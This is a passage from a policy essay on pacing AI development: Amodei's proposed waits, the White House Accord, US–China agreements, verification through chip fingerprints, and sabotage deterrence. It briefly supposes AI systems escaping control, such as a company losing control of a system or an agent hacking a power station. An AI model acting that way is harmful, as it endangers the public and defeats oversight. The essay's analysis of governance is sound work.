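The wait is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. Suppose that one generation of AI takes six months to build and that each generation halves the time needed for the next. Five generations would then take less than a year, and the fifth would take only 11 days. If the company had to wait 75 days before starting each of the last four, all five would take nearly 22 months, and the fifth would take almost three. So the wait makes the most difference when progress is fastest. (In practice it would add less,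 because the company could keep working with its older models.)

A single wait of 75 days would fit easily within a lead of eight months. Four would take ten months and use up the lead, unless China also waited or lacked the chips to catch up. Amodei's condition could therefore end the slowdown partway through an intelligence explosion, when the danger might be greatest.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely. His opposition to a pause is in tension with Anthropic's statement in June, though a company could want the ability to pause in an emergency without wanting to pause now.

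### Objections from Washington, Beijing and supporters of a ban

President Trump mainly objects that new rules could make the United States lose its lead. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September this concern made him reluctant to add guardrails. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that he wanted to leave AI regulation as it was and regarded the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Amodei's plan largely accepts the president's premise, since it lets the country slow down alone only while it is ahead, using some of its lead for safety.

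David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an established company was writing rules to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in such rules. But the proposed wait would bind whichever company had the strongest model, and for much of this year that has been Anthropic. Sacks's complaint applies better to the costs of testing and paperwork, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

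Dave Karpf shares some of this suspicion but wants more government control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while its chief executive calls for everyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he attacks Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish a report or leave. This was a good objection to the September plan, but the November proposal partly answers it by giving the government power to block training.

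China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to prevent Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. The Chinese commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. Xiao Qian, a researcher, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

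Their complaint resembles the Soviet one about the Baruch Plan, and later events have made it more convincing. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, as Amodei had asked, but it has not required American companies to slow down. Advocates of chip controls can answer that the controls make restraint safer by giving the United States more time. The United States could also trade the controls for an agreement, but Amodei wants to keep them even while seeking one. It is unclear what else the United States could offer that China wants as much.

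Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a better model would by itself bring military dominance. Like Katzke and Futerman, he warns that an overwhelming American lead would look to China like "a closing window".

People who want a full halt think Amodei asks for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so building it more slowly would still end in extinction. They want a worldwide ban, and Senator Sanders has made a similar proposal to Congress. The industry's usual reply, which Martin describes as a kind of fatalism, is that someone will eventually invent the technology if it is possible, so an indefinite pause is impractical.

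That reply is weaker than it seems, because a ban that delayed superintelligence by 20 years could save everyone even if it eventually failed, provided that researchers used the time well. Amodei's claim that a pause would let authoritarian states go first applies only if America pauses without China. His real disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether a year or two of research would be enough to make AI safe. METR's doubts about Anthropic's own evidence suggest that he should not be very confident that it would.

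### What the companies promised at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
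- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

The outside audits would be an improvement if companies let the auditors see enough. But none of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to delay a dangerous model. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so a company that breaks it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and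 independent.

Since then Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which it had already promised to do. OpenAI released its next flagship model in November, and Amodei was still asking for a law that month. The Accord may have made outside scrutiny more normal, but it has not visibly slowed anyone down. It also doesn't cover Chinese companies, so it gives the government in the opening example no assurance about its rival.

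### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026:

| Meeting | Result on AI | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Nothing signed | What either side would accept |
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents | What counts as an incident |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side will put this into practice |

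The AI talks between Trump and Xi in May produced nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Before the September meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a channel for AI incident alerts. The two countries left chip controls out of that discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Both governments then confirmed the channel, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

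Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could make both countries' AI safer without either slowing down.

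Reports differ on what the leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. A narrower agreement is better supported. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The new agreement is broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is equally hard to check.

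*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disagreements about AI chips unresolved. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the latest American chip restrictions would test the improved relationship.

These agreements could still prevent a war. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station's computers, a warning from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But neither country has promised to delay any AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their nuclear arsenals in 1972. Waiting another nine years for limits on AI would probably be too long.

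The meetings also suggest that China is not the only obstacle to an agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the American president rejected international rules. Xi may have called for cooperation only to look responsible, or to get the chip controls lifted. The United States could test whether he was serious by offering a specific agreement with inspections, but neither side seems to have proposed one.

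### How a country could check that its rival had slowed down

Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that hold these chips are hard to hide, so inspectors could count them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) study how countries could check compliance with AI agreements even if each expected the others to spy and cheat. They are fairly optimistic, though the more demanding agreements would need further research and preparation.

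In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for, which their location alone does not show. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would take the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A secret training run would leave fingerprints that matched no record.

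Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of a country's chips. If a secret run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. But this works only if the inspectors know about all the chips. A country could have hidden some before the agreement began, or smuggled them in later.

Better training methods would make it easier to hide the training of a dangerous model. Suppose training one takes 100,000 chips today, and researchers cut that number by two thirds each year. After four years it would take only about 1,200. An agreement that limited chips but allowed research on training methods would become harder to check each year. Limiting the research would be even harder, since a few people can do it in an ordinary office.

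Pacing is also harder to check than a halt. Under a full halt, a large data centre running at full power is suspicious in itself. Under Amodei's proposed wait, a company may use its new model to serve customers but not to design the next one. From outside, the two uses look much the same. Someone would have to see what the company's researchers and agents were working on, which is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators essential. China is unlikely to let Americans watch its engineers work, and the United States would probably refuse Chinese inspectors too. A neutral body might be more acceptable, but its staff could still leak or steal secrets, and their knowledge of the data centres could help an enemy attack the sites.

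Inspectors don't have to catch every violation immediately. If they would detect cheating within two months, a country that cheated could gain roughly two months of progress before the other side responded. A country with an eight-month lead could tolerate this fairly easily, but two evenly matched countries might not be able to, especially during an intelligence explosion. Agreeing early would therefore be safer, while two months of cheating would still gain a country little.

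### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries could restrain each other without a treaty. If a country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply with malware, and bomb the building only as a last resort. Each country would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

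Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted in 2025 that this would be stable. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in at least one important way, because a country retaliates with nuclear weapons after an unmistakable attack but would have to sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeded. It would have to rely on spies to learn how close the project was, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for domination. It might therefore act too late to stop the project, or act too early and start a war over an ordinary AI system.

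Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer can keep copies of its software and spread its work over many data centres, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. Fear of attack would give it a reason to hide its work and hurry. A threat of sabotage has to be believable, and a country would hardly risk nuclear war unless it expected near-total defeat, the premise that IAPS examined.

A defender of the idea can reply that even unreliable sabotage could deter, because a government might hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a project that a rival had a good chance of ruining. That is plausible for covert sabotage, which is cheaper than bombing and less likely to lead to war. But the threat discourages only projects that look like bids for dominance. It would do little to stop a company from losing control of a system that its rivals had mistaken for a commercial product.

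The threat may be more useful as a penalty for breaking an agreement. Inspectors could then provide the evidence that a country would otherwise have to get from spies, and the treaty could state which violations justified a response. The penalty would also help with Karpf's objection, since no court can enforce a promise between governments. However, few generals would recommend this arrangement, because each country would have to leave its data centres open to attack.

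### Delay now or negotiate later

Two proposals from 2026 go further than Amodei's. One is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Lawfare, *Plan A* sets out policies for delaying superintelligence and argues that without a delay, the disruption from highly capable AI would outweigh the benefits. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

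The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Countries would agree now to meet when an explosion was about to begin, and would write the necessary treaties then.

Kokotajlo's approach would require governments to accept a long delay, with its drawbacks, because of a danger that many of them doubt. MacAskill's would require much less of them today, and by the time the convention met, delegates would know more about what AI could do and how dangerous it was. His approach might suit leaders who think talk of superintelligence is exaggerated, since they would be promising to act only if they turned out to be wrong.

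The drawback is that the leading country would have to stop and negotiate just when it was closest to winning. In the formal models, cooperation is easiest while AGI still seems some way off. Negotiations also take time. The United Nations commission discussed the Baruch Plan for six months in 1946 without reaching agreement. An intelligence explosion might not leave that long unless the leading countries had already agreed to wait while they talked.

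A government could prepare for both a short pause and a long delay without committing to the long delay in advance. It could agree with its rival now on which test results would trigger a convention and on how long development would stop. Either plan would need inspectors whom both sides trusted and a register of chips. Setting these up would probably take longer than any convention could be postponed, so the work would have to start before either government had decided to slow down.
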